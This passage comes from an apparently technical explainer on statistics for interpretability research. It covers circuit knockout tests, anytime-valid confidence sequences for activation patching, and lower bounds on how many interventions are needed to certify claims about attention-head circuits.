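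The circuits did better on the less strict tests. The induction and docstring circuits outperformed random circuits containing 30% of the model's connections, and the IOI and greater-than circuits outperformed random circuits containing 90%. Knocking out any of the four did more damage than knocking out random connections from outside it. The docstring circuit no longer passed this knockout test when the random connections were drawn from the whole model.

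A pass that rests on failing to reject the null hypothesis is weak evidence here, because the induction data had only 40 sequences and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss a real failure. They also found that the effect of a knockout depended on the replacement values. For IOI and greater-than, knocking out the whole model did less damage than knocking out the circuit when the values came from altered prompts, but not when they were zeros. They conclude that damage from a knockout is not enough to judge a circuit.

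The partial necessity test is easy to adapt to one unit. The researcher calculates the mean difference in ablation effects for the candidate head and for each other head in the same layer, then counts how many of the others reach the candidate's value.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

Interventions take a lot of compute, so researchers often look at the results as they arrive and stop when the answer seems clear. With an ordinary test, this raises the false positive rate. A researcher who checks at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first p-value below 0.05 will reject a true null hypothesis about 19% of the time.

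Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_1, C_2, \dots$ such that

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for all } n) \ge 1-\delta.$$

Here $\theta$ is the average score over a stated distribution of inputs and interventions. All the intervals contain $\theta$ at once with this probability, so the researcher can stop at any time and for any reason.

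A simple version uses only the number of interventions and the range of the score. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, its interval after 2,000 interventions extends 0.070 to each side. If the sample size is fixed in advance, the interval extends 0.030 to each side, so allowing early stopping more than doubles the width.

A version of the confidence sequence based on betting is much narrower when the scores vary little. For each possible average $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against $m$ being the true average. If $m$ is the true average, the gambler has no advantage, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The sequence therefore excludes every $m$ against which the gambler has reached 20 units.

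Asiaee applied both versions to IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The score was the share of normal behaviour restored by replacing the circuit's activations in a corrupted prompt with those from the original prompt. The 13-head circuit restored 97.2% on average. The betting version took 102 interventions to establish that the true average was at least 90%, and 357 to establish that it was at least 95%. The simple version needed 1,875 for the 90% claim and could not establish 95% within 2,000.

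The guarantee assumes independent draws, so prompts from shared templates need the same care as before. It also requires a bounded score, so Asiaee cuts off values below 0 and above 1, which treats a patch that makes the model worse as having no effect. The guarantee covers only the stated interventions. In a small image classifier, one simplified version of the network matched the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Narrow intervals also do not show that the score measures the right thing. The 3-head IOI circuit restored 96.4%, so the score hardly distinguishes it from the 13-head circuit.

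### What finite experiments can certify

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask how many interventions a claim requires. They define an information distance $D^*$, which is the average evidence that one intervention provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim would be false. If $D^*$ is zero, no number of interventions can establish the claim. Otherwise, any procedure that is certain to establish it eventually, with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, needs on average at least

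$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

interventions.

This gives a minimum for the single-token test. Suppose the researcher draws one relevant and one irrelevant token from each new document and records which ablation does more damage. The claim is that the relevant one wins more than half of the time. If it wins with probability $q$,

$$D^* = q\ln\frac{q}{0.5} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.5}.$$

With $q = 0.7$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the researcher needs at least 36 documents on average. With $q = 0.55$ the minimum is about 600, so the 100 documents in the invented data set would usually be too few.

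He et al. tested claims of the form "at most $k$ heads are enough". A set of heads is enough if replacing its outputs at the last token with those from a second prompt makes the model prefer the second prompt's answer more than, say, 90% of the time. They tested seven models of up to 7.6 billion parameters on three tasks. For each claim, they published in advance a predicted range for the number of interventions needed, rather than a sample size or stopping point. They established 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions for each. The number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of them.

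The success rate partly reflects the choice of claims, because He and colleagues ran only tests they predicted would fit within their budget. The 5% error rate applies to each claim separately, so some of the 220 could be false. However, every set also passed the threshold on new prompts.

Estimating each set's success rate and reporting the best was much less reliable than the procedure from He et al. In six GPT-2 models, when the best set was half a percentage point below the threshold, this simpler method produced a false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The He et al. procedure made no such error in 3,600 runs.

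One successful set shows that $k$ heads are enough, but showing that fewer are not enough requires ruling out every smaller set, which took about 1,000 interventions for single heads and 100,000 to 300,000 for pairs. For recalling capital cities, the smallest set had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in models from the same family with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate. These sets carry the answer at the last token but do not include the components that computed it earlier, which still ran normally on the first prompt.

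### What activations alone can show

Comparing activations takes much less compute than intervening. Running the model once on each of the 100 documents gives the activations of all 16,384 SAE features at all 50,000 tokens. Ablating every feature at every token would take about 819 million runs. Gradient-based approximations need far fewer, but Mueller and colleagues note that the simplest kind approximates the true effects poorly.

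The comparison also uses activations that the model really produces, so spoofing is not a concern, and the comparison can cover any text. The IOI experiments of Asiaee and of He and colleagues used prompts built for the task, so they cannot show what the same heads do in a news story or a computer program.

Activations alone can also refute a claim that a unit fires only on relevant tokens. The sparse feature used earlier fires on 300 relevant tokens and 980 irrelevant ones. If a check confirms that most of those 980 are correctly labelled, the feature does not fire only where induction happens. The model might still use the feature only for induction, which the single-token ablation test could reveal.
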